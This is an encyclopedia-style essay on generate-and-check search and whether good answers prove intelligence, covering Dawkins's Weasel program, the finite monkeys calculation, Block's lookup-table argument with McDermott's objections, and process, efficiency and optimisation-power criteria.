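# Generate-and-Check Search and the Criteria for Intelligence

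## What generate-and-check search is

Generate-and-check search is a way of solving problems by producing candidate answers and keeping those that pass a test. A person who has forgotten a password and types likely ones until the account opens is using this method, as is a program that tries key after key on an encrypted file. The method matters to the theory of intelligence because its results can look like the work of a mind. Given enough tries, and a test that separates good candidates from bad ones, a process with no understanding of mathematics or chess can output a proof or a strong move. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a process is intelligent. The answer affects what "intelligence", "creativity" and "superintelligence" (usually, a system that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks) should mean.

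### Proposer, checker and search space

The proposer (or generator) produces candidates, and the checker (or verifier) accepts or rejects them. The search space is the set of all candidates the proposer could produce.

A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits each can be opened by generate-and-check search. The hand that turns the dials is the proposer, the bolt is the checker, and the search space is the 10,000 possible combinations. Checking a combination takes little effort and never gives a wrong result, but it shows only whether the whole combination is correct. The lock has its combination built in, but not every checker contains the answer. For example, someone who doesn't know the factors of 8,633 can check whether 89 is one of them with a single division.

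A search is blind when the choice of the next candidate uses no information about where good answers lie. Spinning the dials at random is blind, and so is counting up from 0000, which never repeats a combination but doesn't use any information about which one is right. A search is guided when knowledge or earlier results make good candidates more likely to come early. Suppose half of all owners set their lock to a day and a month. A thief who knows this can start with the 366 possible dates and have an even chance of opening the lock within 366 tries, while counting up from 0000 would take 5,000 tries to give the same chance. Earlier results can also guide a search. If the lock is worn and clicks whenever a dial reaches its right digit, the thief can set the dials one by one and will need at most 40 tries (10 + 10 + 10 + 10), instead of up to 10,000 (10 × 10 × 10 × 10) without the click.

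Brute-force search relies on trying many candidates rather than choosing them well, and in its pure form it tries every one. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines *brute force* as a programming style that relies on the machine's processing power instead of the programmer's intelligence to simplify the problem. Its standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route from Boston through N other cities. The brute-force program lists every possible order and compares the lengths, including orders that any driver would immediately reject. This guarantees that it finds the best route, but 15 cities already give 1,307,674,368,000 routes, which take about 15 days to check at a million routes a second, and 20 cities would take some 77,000 years. The same entry notes that brute force can still be sensible for small problems, where computer time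 costs less than the programmer's time needed to develop a cleverer method.

### The arithmetic of trying

Suppose one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For any p above zero, this approaches 1 as N grows. The expected number of tries, E, includes the first try and, with probability 1 − p, another E tries, because a failure leaves the searcher where they started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. For the bicycle lock, that is 10,000 random tries. Counting up without repeats halves the average to about 5,000. But after 10,000 random tries, the chance of having opened the lock is only 63%, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000 tries.

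When p is very small, the difficulty is easier to state in bits, as log2(1/p). Each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries. A 10-bit problem is as hard as getting ten heads in a row from a fair coin. The bicycle lock is a 13.3-bit problem.

Work on language models uses the same formula. Repeated sampling means asking one model the same question many times and selecting among its answers. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the chance of solving one problem within k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, assuming a perfect checker. Averaging over many problems is more complicated because p differs from one to the next. If a model solves one problem on half its tries and another on one try in a thousand, ten tries at each will solve about 50% of them on average, but putting the average p into the formula would predict 94%. Hard problems make the solved share rise more slowly with k. *More Bang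 for the Buck* derives that if the number of very hard problems follows a power law near p = 0, the unsolved share shrinks only as a power of k, much more slowly than the exponential fall for any single problem.

All of this assumes that the checker is always right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. It splits the success rate for a single proposer into two factors: the chance that the checker accepts anything, and the chance that what it accepts is correct. More tries raise only the first factor. Suppose a problem is as hard as the bicycle lock, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one in a thousand wrong ones. It will accept about ten wrong candidates for each right one, so the success rate cannot exceed about 9%, however long the search runs. Blind search therefore needs a checker whose false acceptance rate is well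 below p, and harder problems require a lower rate.

Experiments in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found something like this ceiling. As the model produced more samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among them kept rising and passed 95%. But three common checkers for picking out the correct answer (a majority vote, a second model that scores the answers, and a vote that uses those scores) levelled off at around 100 samples.

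### The Weasel sentence

In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins gave an example that shows the difference between blind and guided search. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. It has 28 characters, each of which can be any of 27 symbols (26 capitals and the space). There are 27^28 possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10^40, so the difficulty is 133 bits. This search has ten times as many bits of difficulty as the bicycle lock and about 10^36 times as many candidates. A machine that typed 10^18 random strings a second would take, on average, about 380 trillion years to produce the target, or about 27,000 times the age of the universe.

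Dawkins's second program also starts from a random string, but it makes many copies of that string with occasional random errors, compares them with the target sentence, and keeps the closest one, "however slightly" it resembles the target. That copy becomes the parent of the next generation. In three runs the program reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour in a slow programming language, and 11 seconds in a faster one.

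A simplified version shows why this search needs far fewer copies than blind typing. Suppose each copy differs from its parent in exactly one randomly chosen letter, and the parent is kept if no copy improves on it. There are 28 positions and 26 other symbols for each, so there are 728 possible changes. If k letters are still wrong, k of those changes are improvements, and the expected number of copies needed to find one is 728/k. Summing from k = 28 down to k = 1 gives about 2,900 copies, against 10^40 for blind typing. With a hundred copies per generation, the search takes about 45 generations, in line with Dawkins's runs. The last letter takes longest because only one of the 728 changes corrects it, but the 27 correct letters are kept in the meantime.

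The copying errors in this program are as random as the blind typist's keystrokes, but the checker is different. In the blind version, it returns yes or no, and each "no" rules out one string in 10^40, which is almost no information. In the cumulative version, it picks the best of a batch. Picking one copy out of a hundred supplies at most log2(100), or 6.6 bits, so 133 bits take at least 20 generations. By the definition above, a search with a random proposer is still guided if earlier results determine where the next candidates come from, so the cumulative program is a guided search.

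Those 133 bits were in the checker from the start, because Dawkins had typed the sentence in. Two creationist writers, Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland, objected in 1998 that the program was supposed to show selection working without intelligence, yet an intelligent person chose the target. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1*, an entry in an archive of replies to creationist arguments, answers that Dawkins meant the program to demonstrate how cumulative selection differs from single-step selection, not to model evolution as a whole. Dawkins had warned his readers that the program is misleading on this point, since biological evolution has no distant target. The reply works as a defence of Dawkins, but the objection is correct about the program, and anyone who credits a search with cleverness should first look at what its checker already contained.

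### What a finite number of monkeys could type

The popular example of blind search is a monkey at a typewriter who eventually produces Shakespeare. The idea is mathematically sound, because if an event has a fixed chance above zero on each independent trial, the probability that it never happens shrinks towards zero as the trials continue. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024), Woodcock and Falletta considered what happens when the number of monkeys and the time are finite. They assumed a 30-key keyboard and chimpanzees that press one random key a second, day and night, for a working life of 10^9 seconds (a little over 30 years). They kept the chimpanzee population at its present size of about 200,000 until the heat death of the universe, which they put at 10^100 years from now.

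| Target text | Expected keystrokes | Chance within one chimpanzee's life | Chance before the heat death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | about 5% | almost 1 |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | about 10^−25 | almost 1 |
| *Curious George* (1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | about 10^−15,146 | 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
| All of Shakespeare (884,647 words) | 10^7,448,366 | about 10^−7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

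The important drop is between the second row and the third. Together, the chimpanzees press about 6 × 10^112 keys before the heat death, which is enough to expect a given string of about 76 characters, or one line of print. Anything longer is out of reach, and more monkeys or faster typing would barely help, since each added character multiplies the work by 30. Woodcock accepts that the infinite theorem is true, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Chimpanzees Could Never Randomly Type the Complete Works of Shakespeare, Study Finds* quotes him as saying it has "no relevance to our own universe".

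Woodcock and Falletta deliberately set aside the question of whether a text someone wrote on purpose and an identical text produced by accident are the same output. They note that generative AI has made this question pressing.

### The three-step argument

The case against judging intelligence by answers alone can be put in three steps:

1. Blind proposing with a reliable checker will eventually output any answer the checker can recognise.
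2. A process that only proposes blindly and checks is not intelligent.
3. So a good answer does not prove that its producer is intelligent.

Step 1 is the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N in words, so it holds only under the same conditions. The answer has to lie in the search space, the proposer has to have some chance of hitting it, and the checker must not fill the output with wrong answers. Even then, "eventually" may mean longer than any universe lasts. This matters less than it seems to, because Step 3 is only the claim that good answers are possible without intelligence, and one possible case is enough to establish that. There are also actual cases when the answer is short: a thief can open a bicycle's combination lock in an afternoon by trying every code, without any insight.

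Step 2 is a judgement about what the word "intelligent" covers, not a mathematical claim, and most of the dispute is about it. It is easy to accept when the checker is a bolt, but harder when the checker can tell a great play from a mediocre one, because a part that can do that looks rather intelligent itself. Step 2 applies only to processes that do nothing but propose blindly and check, so it does not apply to the thief who starts with dates or settle the case of the cumulative Weasel program.

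A success that blind search could have produced does not prove intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it. Suppose that one passer-by in a hundred knows the combination of a certain bicycle lock, and a passer-by opens it at the first try. A blind guess would succeed only once in 10,000 times, so the odds that this person knew the combination are now about 100 to 1. Suppose instead that the passer-by had the lock at home, with time for 100,000 random tries. Blind guessing would almost certainly have opened it, so the chance that this person knew the combination stays at about one in a hundred. The open lock is strong evidence in the first case and almost no evidence in the second because the number of tries differs. In general, if each blind guess has probability p of succeeding and there are N tries, success multiplies the odds of knowledge over blind search by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^N), which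 is roughly 1/(Np) when Np is small.

By that measure, a complete Shakespeare is overwhelming evidence against blind typing, because Woodcock and Falletta's probabilities are so small. But it doesn't show what did produce the text, which could still have come from memory or copying. Similarly, the passer-by may have worked out the combination or read it off a note, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a whole conversation by looking up stored replies.

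If answers are not proof of intelligence, then either something else must decide whether a system is intelligent or step 2 is wrong. There are four candidate criteria. Under the output criterion, a system is intelligent if everything it says, and everything it would say, is what an intelligent being would say. The process criterion, which Block called "psychologism", makes intelligence depend on the inner processing that produces the answers. The efficiency criterion measures intelligence by how few tries or resources a system needs to reach good answers. The generality criterion measures it by the range of problems for which a system can reach good answers, including problems its builders did not foresee.

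## Whether answers alone can show intelligence

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The output criterion descends from this test, although Turing claimed less for it than many later writers did. He accepted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a human and fail for that reason, so he considered passing sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. In a BBC broadcast quoted by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether it thinks, but was "near enough" for his purposes.

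The judge is a weak point in the test, because a crude program may fool some people and not others. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple program, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words in each message and returning a stock reply. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out "father", which ranked above "everybody" on its list, and asked what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

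In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block removed the judge from the criterion. He assumed, as a concession to his opponents, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on human opinion. Under his restated criterion, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The criterion requires only the capacity, so intelligent beings can meet it even if they don't reply, perhaps because they are paralysed or would rather seem stupid.

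This form of the criterion survives objections that had already defeated similar accounts of pain. Behaviourists held that to be in pain is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, but an actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. It is much harder to see how anything could seem intelligent in every possible conversation without being intelligent, but Block set out to describe a machine that could.

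### The lookup machine

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A typist can produce only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which everything one party says is sensible. There are finitely many of these too, so a large enough team could in principle list them all.
3. A simple machine that searches the list can respond sensibly to anything a judge types during the hour, so it meets the criterion.
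4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Suppose the judge opens with a question about the weather. The machine goes through its list, finds the strings that begin with that question, chooses one of them at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, chooses one and types its fourth sentence. Every string is sensible from beginning to end, so the machine's replies always fit the conversation, even though it only compares letters. For a longer test, the team writes longer strings.

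A smaller version stores a tree instead of a list, with one prepared reply for each thing the judge might say at each point. Suppose there were only 10 possible remarks per turn, each with 10 sensible replies. A conversation of three turns each would have a million sensible strings, but the tree would need only 1,110 replies (10 + 100 + 1,000). The team would also have to choose a personality for the machine, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's.

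Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute logically, so the argument depends on premise 4. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". It doesn't work anything out during the conversation, and its cleverest remark takes no more processing than its dullest. McDermott, who rejects the argument, admits that almost everyone who hears it agrees with its conclusion. He also traces the idea to 1956, when the AI pioneer John McCarthy briefly mentioned a lookup machine. McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, already believed that a definition of thinking must consider how a machine arrives at its responses.

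### Making the list by generate-and-check

Block's team uses "imagination and judgment" to write its strings, but judgment would be enough. A program could act as a blind proposer, printing every possible string of 500 characters in alphabetical order. Judges could then act as the checker, deleting the strings in which the machine's side of the conversation doesn't make sense. The remaining strings would be the list for a 500-character conversation.

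The 95 printable characters on a keyboard, including the space, can form 95^500 strings of 500 characters, or about 7 × 10^988. Shannon estimated in 1951, from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text, that English carries about one bit of information per character. At that rate, about 2^500 of the strings, or 3 × 10^150, are plausible exchanges, so the judges would keep about one string in 10^838. By the measure used above, finding one of these is a problem of about 2,785 bits, compared with 133 bits for the Weasel sentence.

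A table made this way is an extreme case of step 1 of the three-step argument. Blind proposing with a reliable checker outputs every conversation that the checker can recognise as sensible, including brilliant ones. The only intelligence that went into the table is the ability to recognise a sensible reply, and this changes who deserves credit for the replies. When the lookup machine makes a good pun, Block imagines the programmers praising the colleague who thought of it. But if the team only deleted strings, nobody thought of the pun. It came up in an alphabetical listing of strings, and a judge who got the joke left it in.

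The finished machine also runs a generate-and-check search during the conversation. It goes through the strings on its tape one by one and checks whether each begins with the words typed so far. A child who can't read could do this by comparing shapes. The difficult check, whether a string makes sense, was finished before the judge typed anything, so the machine is a clearer example than one that checks for sense during the test. A machine that generated random strings during the test and kept the sensible ones would need a part that recognises sense, and most people would hesitate to call that part unintelligent.

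### Whose intelligence the machine shows

Block argues that the lookup machine shows only the intelligence of its programmers, but he denies that the same is true of every machine people build. If programmers gave a machine general methods of learning and problem-solving, it would be intelligent, and the intelligence would belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to its parents. The lookup machine is different because its replies are already stored in it, word for word, before anyone asks for them.

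Block compares the case to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Anyone who finds out how he does it stops taking his chess as evidence of his intelligence. The example also answers the complaint that Block has invented a new meaning for "intelligence", because people already stop calling someone like Jones a genius when they discover how he gets his results.

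Block ultimately attributes the lookup machine's lack of intelligence to the simplicity of its processing, not to copying. In a footnote, he considers an identical machine that came into existence through a cosmic accident. It has no programmers to copy, but he says it would be just as unintelligent because its information processing is still "of the most elementary sort". Block says that the machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles, and admits that he can't say much more. His objection doesn't require a fuller account, just as anyone could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better definition. Still, his argument rules out only one kind of processing, and it leaves the process criterion with almost no account of what kind intelligence requires.

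Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent, which leaves room for many different ways that do. This protects him from a charge of chauvinism. He imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and enjoy human films, but whose minds work on quite different principles, and he regards them as obviously intelligent.

He also responds briefly to several other objections. One is that the machine would know nothing of recent events, and he replies that Robinson Crusoe wouldn't either. Another is that it could only handle a test of limited length, which he says is also true of people, because they die. He says that asking what he would conclude if human brains turned out to be lookup machines is like asking an atheist what he would conclude if he turned out to be God.

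In a 2005 reply to Block, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami attacked the step from premise 4 to the conclusion. He agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but put the fault in its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing, so that the example supports a form of behaviourism. This view requires a flaw in the behaviour. One candidate is that the machine's words connect with nothing else it does, whereas a person who says it is raining will also take an umbrella. This is a fair complaint about a machine that only types, but Block also describes a robot with a table for everything it does. If the robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, there are only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, and the programmers could in principle prepare a movement for each, including taking an umbrella when it rains. The objection would then need a flaw in behaviour that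 matches an intelligent being's in every situation, and it is hard to see what that could be.

### How large the table would be

Block's own estimate starts from 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, a figure he takes from the psychologist George Miller. He supposes that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10^1,500 strings. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

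No table could hold even all the short conversations. The 3 × 10^150 plausible exchanges of 500 characters would each fill less than half a page, but they outnumber the atoms in the universe by a factor of more than 10^70. At one atom per entry, there are only enough atoms for exchanges of about 266 characters, or some 45 words. The tree needs somewhat fewer entries because it stores one reply for each series of remarks by the judge. If the judge types half of the 500 characters, there are only 2^250 plausible series, or about 2 × 10^75. But Block's criterion requires a sensible reply to *anything*, and a judge may type gibberish. There are about 10^494 ways to type 250 characters. With no restrictions on the judge, the entries outnumber the atoms after about 40 characters, which a fast typist can type in under ten seconds.

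McDermott limits the judge to 500 characters per turn and mostly to common words. He estimates about 10^367 possible messages for a single turn, and about 10^17,500 points in a conversation of 50 exchanges. (Multiplying his figures gives 10^18,350, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) The machine needs little memory to keep its place, since a number between 1 and 10^17,500 takes only about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes, to write down, but whatever connects each place to the right reply is enormous.

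The computer scientist Stuart Shieber concluded from physics alone that a memorising machine could pass a test of at most a few seconds. In a 2014 paper, which his blog post *…“blockhead” argument…* summarises, he calculated how much information space-time can store and transmit. Transmission matters because no signal travels faster than light, so a machine with its memory spread across a galaxy could not answer promptly.

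Block suggests several ways to shrink the table. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The machine could imitate someone who gets bored or rambles without listening, and a small tree could be combined with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott replies that these methods either shrink the table too little or turn the machine into a different kind of program. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name, a pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program that stores the name in a variable needs only one branch, but it now keeps track of facts. Shrinking the program in this way until it fits into the universe would amount to serious research in artificial intelligence, and nobody could then assume that the result was unintelligent.

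### Whether impossibility matters

Block mainly answers the size objection by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, the definition has to hold in every conceivable case, including those that physics forbids. He adds that physics might not forbid the machine. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit into a human head. Even if physics does forbid it, the obstacle comes from the size of particles and the speed of light, which have nothing to do with what thinking is.

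This answer works against a definition of intelligence, but not against the narrower claim that, in the actual world, a machine that can hold a long and unrestricted conversation is intelligent, because an impossible machine is no exception to that claim. McDermott cites the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argued in 2009 that Turing never claimed more than this. Shieber, in his 2007 defence of the test, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a 2011 essay, also argue that because a lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, a machine of reasonable size that keeps passing must be doing something other than looking up replies. Block's conceptual argument therefore survives the physical impossibility of his machine, but the machine is not a practical worry for long conversations.

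But the practical version of the criterion no longer relies on answers alone. Someone applying it infers from the answers and a limit on the machine's size that the machine isn't a table. The limit is a fact about what is inside the machine, and the inference is about how it produces its replies. Block made a similar point against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had responded to an earlier version of Block's paper in 1978 by amending the criterion. Dennett required the system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, an idea from the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. (Dennett later argued, in 1985, that the table's size makes it irrelevant to Turing's test.) Block replied that a condition on how the system searches is a condition on its processing, so Dennett had conceded what Block set out to prove.

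He also found the amendment ambiguous. If it only requires a system to postpone the explosion long enough to pass, some reduced version of the lookup machine might qualify. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would become unmanageable on longer problems. The efficiency criterion addresses the larger question of how to measure intelligence by the resources a system uses.

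In another of Block's examples, a computer calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and uses the results to move a robot exactly as the philosopher would move. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it needs no huge table and a longer conversation causes no combinatorial explosion. Block thinks this computer is only computing trajectories, not doing philosophy. This intuition has much less support than his intuition about the lookup machine, and he admits that his argument is incomplete. The lookup machine seemed unintelligent because it did almost nothing, whereas the particle computer performs an immense number of calculations, which reproduce every change in the philosopher's brain. Someone can therefore accept premise 4 for the table and reject the corresponding claim about the simulation.

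### A table compiled from a mind

McDermott grants the impossible table for the sake of argument, and his central objection concerns where it came from. He begins with an actor who takes the test in person, pretending to be Aunt Bertha, so the judge is plainly talking to a human being. Next, 10^367 actors each record a reply to one possible opening message, and the judge hears the recording that fits. Then a larger crowd prepares replies two turns ahead, then three, until the actors have recorded the whole tree before the test begins. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to actors, although the delay keeps getting longer. He therefore excludes any table made by people. This would probably also exclude the table made by deleting strings, since each of its replies reaches the judge only because a person approved it.

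McDermott then offers a way to make the table without people. Suppose a computer program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. In outline, it runs a loop that reads a message, reacts to it in light of her beliefs, updates those beliefs, and reads the next message. Compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run, often speed up a loop by writing out its steps several times in a row. Since an hour allows only finitely many messages, one could write out the loop in this way for every possible conversation. The result is the lookup table, a vast collection of rules of the form "if the messages so far are these, print this". Every transformation preserves the program's behaviour. He asks which transformation made the intelligence disappear, finds no plausible candidate, and concludes that nobody can rule out that the table is intelligent.

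McDermott also thinks people focus on the wrong thing when they imagine a clerk who looks up replies without understanding them. The clerk is only one part of the system, and what that part understands doesn't settle what the whole understands. If the table has mental states, he argues, they are Aunt Bertha's, so it might remember that the judge set it three sums, but not that it looked up the answers.

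The objection weakens premise 4 but probably doesn't overturn it. A series of small changes with no obvious boundary can still lead from one thing to its opposite, as hair loss leads to baldness. Another difficulty is when the thinking happens. To store finished replies rather than instructions for working them out, the compiler must first work them out itself, in effect by running the model of Aunt Bertha through every possible conversation. All her thinking is then over before the judge arrives, and the table plays back the results. By McDermott's own reasoning about the actors, a delay doesn't turn a recording into a participant in the conversation. If that holds for actors, it should hold for the model too.

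### Intelligence as a kind of process

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply what Block left open, a positive account of the processing that intelligence requires. It holds that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished product is only a trace of that activity. It calls two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs match, which is all that Turing's test examines. Two systems are strongly equivalent to the extent that they share seven features of process, even if they realise those features differently. The paper sets aside a stricter standard, which would require the same algorithm and architecture, because a brain and a language model don't need to share these to share a process. The account therefore allows Block's Martians to count as intelligent.

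The seven features appear below with the authors' ratings of nine kinds of AI system. "Displayed" means that a system seems from its output to have the feature but doesn't.

| Feature | What it involves | Rating of current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Making many attempts and refining them through failure | Carried out by all nine kinds, in one case only on hard tasks |
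| Temporal extension | Returning to the same material on different occasions and building on earlier attempts | Displayed only |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Tolerating not knowing, and noticing when a problem is badly posed | Displayed only |
| Feedback with the medium | Changing course when the material resists, as a proof or a canvas can | Carried out by seven kinds |
| Value-laden framing | Judging which problems and moves are worth pursuing | Displayed by one kind, absent from the rest |
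| Social and dialogical accountability | Answering to others who challenge the answer or the framing | Displayed by some, absent from the rest |
| Formative dimension | Changing as a practitioner through the work | Displayed by some, absent from the rest |

A lookup table carries out none of these during a conversation, so the account is consistent with premise 4. Generate-and-check search does slightly better. Richardson and colleagues accept that producing many candidates and discarding the weak ones is enough for generative trial, but they think revision needs something more, such as a system that improves its own drafts. Blind search would therefore get partial credit for one feature out of seven. A slime mould does better than blind search because it strengthens productive paths, prunes others and avoids ground it has already covered, which they count as an instance of the same cycle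 of trial and revision. Readers who think a slime mould is less intelligent than a program that proves theorems will take this as a reason to doubt the list. Some of the features also seem to describe how human professionals develop, and a solitary Martian might do without them.

The proposed "process audits" would measure the features by setting people and machines the same tasks and scoring how they work through them. One task tests whether the solver notices that a problem lacks the information needed to answer it. In another, the testers dispute the solver's answer halfway through, and in a third they introduce new information. But these tests still score behaviour, and a large enough lookup table could pass them by storing the remarks of someone who noticed the missing information or answered the challenge well. It would have more difficulty with a fourth task, in which the solver returns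 to a related problem in a later session, after the testers have removed its record of the first. A lookup machine that lost its place in the conversation would have to start again from the beginning.

In real systems, a difference in process often shows in behaviour. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments, predicts human choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet Richardson and colleagues report that it often still predicts human choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean. This evidence came from the model's answers to questions that its training had not covered. Block's machine would pass such tests only because its table covers every question.

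### Intelligence as outputs per bit

The other proposal of 2026 reaches Block's verdict on the table by calculation. The physicist Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify it. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to give a shorter description of the other. What matters most in Choi's account is how the density changes as the problems get larger. A system *knows* a domain if N grows without limit while C stays fixed, so that the density grows without limit too. It merely memorises if it needs more storage for each new answer.

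Multiplication shows how a table of answers differs from a method. A table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log2(100)/700, or about 0.01. Extending it to 10,000 entries at 7 bits each lowers the density to about 0.0002. Long multiplication needs only the small table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so its density is 6.6n/800. This is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 8.3 for thousand-digit numbers, and it grows without limit as n increases.

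Choi assumes that Block's machine handles conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Its table then has 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each, so its density is about 10^−400. He also argues that no finite table could pass an unlimited test, since a judge can always ask for the product of two numbers beyond the stored range. This doesn't refute Block, whose test has a time limit and whose table covers every question that fits within that limit. Like Dennett's amendment, Choi's measure depends on the system's internals, because C is the length of the system's description and no finite set of answers reveals it.

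Random sources are harder for Choi's criterion to handle. A pseudo-random generator produces random-looking numbers by a fixed rule, and Choi assigns it a density near zero because each number determines the next. A truly random source, such as a device that counts radioactive decays, has a short description and an unlimited supply of independent outputs. Choi concedes that it technically satisfies his criterion, and he relies on correctness to exclude it. But he deliberately left correctness out of the formula because, he argues, what counts as correct depends on the domain.

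A program can produce this result without randomness. A two-line program that prints its input backwards has a fixed length and gives a different output for every input, so its density also grows without limit. By Choi's definition it knows how to reverse text, which is true but falls well short of what Block meant by thought or reason. The measure distinguishes general rules from stored answers, and so gives a quantitative reason why the lookup table seems so stupid, but it doesn't distinguish intelligent rules from trivial ones. This is a serious problem for generate-and-check search, because a random proposer gets the highest possible rating before any checker has tested its output.

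## Efficiency as a criterion of intelligence

Unlike Choi's measure, the efficiency criterion takes into account how many of a random proposer's outputs are useless. Its classic statement comes from Newell and Simon, who in their 1976 Turing Award lecture described problem solving as a form of generate-and-check search. A system with limited resources does better if it generates the likely solutions first. Newell and Simon held that a system is intelligent to the extent that it does this, and that intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

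On this view, blind search has no intelligence by definition, so step 2 of the three-step argument doesn't rest on intuition. Step 3 also follows, because nobody can tell from a finished answer how many failures came before it.

### The British Museum algorithm

Newell and Simon had encountered an extreme version of this contrast twenty years earlier. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. For comparison, they described a method they called the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce every book in the museum. It starts from the axioms, derives everything that follows in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on, checking each result against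 the theorem to be proved.

If a proof exists, this method will find a shortest one. But the work grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are 100 million derivations of eight steps, and the proof of a theorem that needs eight steps could be anywhere among them. A program that could reliably narrow the ten options down to two would have only 256 derivations to try.

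The Logic Theorist narrowed its search by working backwards from the result it was trying to prove. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would give the result directly. If it found none, it looked for a simpler statement that implied the result and tried to prove that instead. It also skipped known theorems that looked too different from its current goal. In this way it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. These shortcuts could make it miss a proof that the British Museum algorithm would eventually find, so a criterion based only on the answers each could give with unlimited time would rank the British Museum algorithm higher.

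Newell and Simon warned in the lecture that the amount of search isn't a measure of intelligence. They said a problem's difficulty depends on how much search it would take to solve without intelligence. That amount can be expressed in bits.

### Optimisation power in bits

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory and risks of AI, proposed a measure of this kind in a blog post called *Optimization*. It needs a space of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. The optimisation power of a process that reaches a certain outcome is

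log2(number of possible outcomes / number of outcomes at least as good)

A process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes has a power of log2(8/2), or 2 bits. One that reaches a one-in-a-million outcome has a power of about 20 bits. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost no arrangement of its atoms would be a vehicle, so its designers had to find one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, even though better cars are possible.

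Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely before any optimisation, which is often unrealistic. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, therefore replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least as well without optimisation. The result depends heavily on the choice of default. A reader of the review pointed out that getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, and that working out how much harder may be most of the problem. The same reader imagined two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation, although both take the same effort to press.

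Power in bits is a numerical version of the output criterion, since it depends only on the result. One of the first comments on Yudkowsky's post observed that if nobody counts the tries, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this by separating power from intelligence, which he suggested measuring by dividing power by the resources used. He summed up his position the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes a process that does well at only one kind of task, as a beaver does at building dams.

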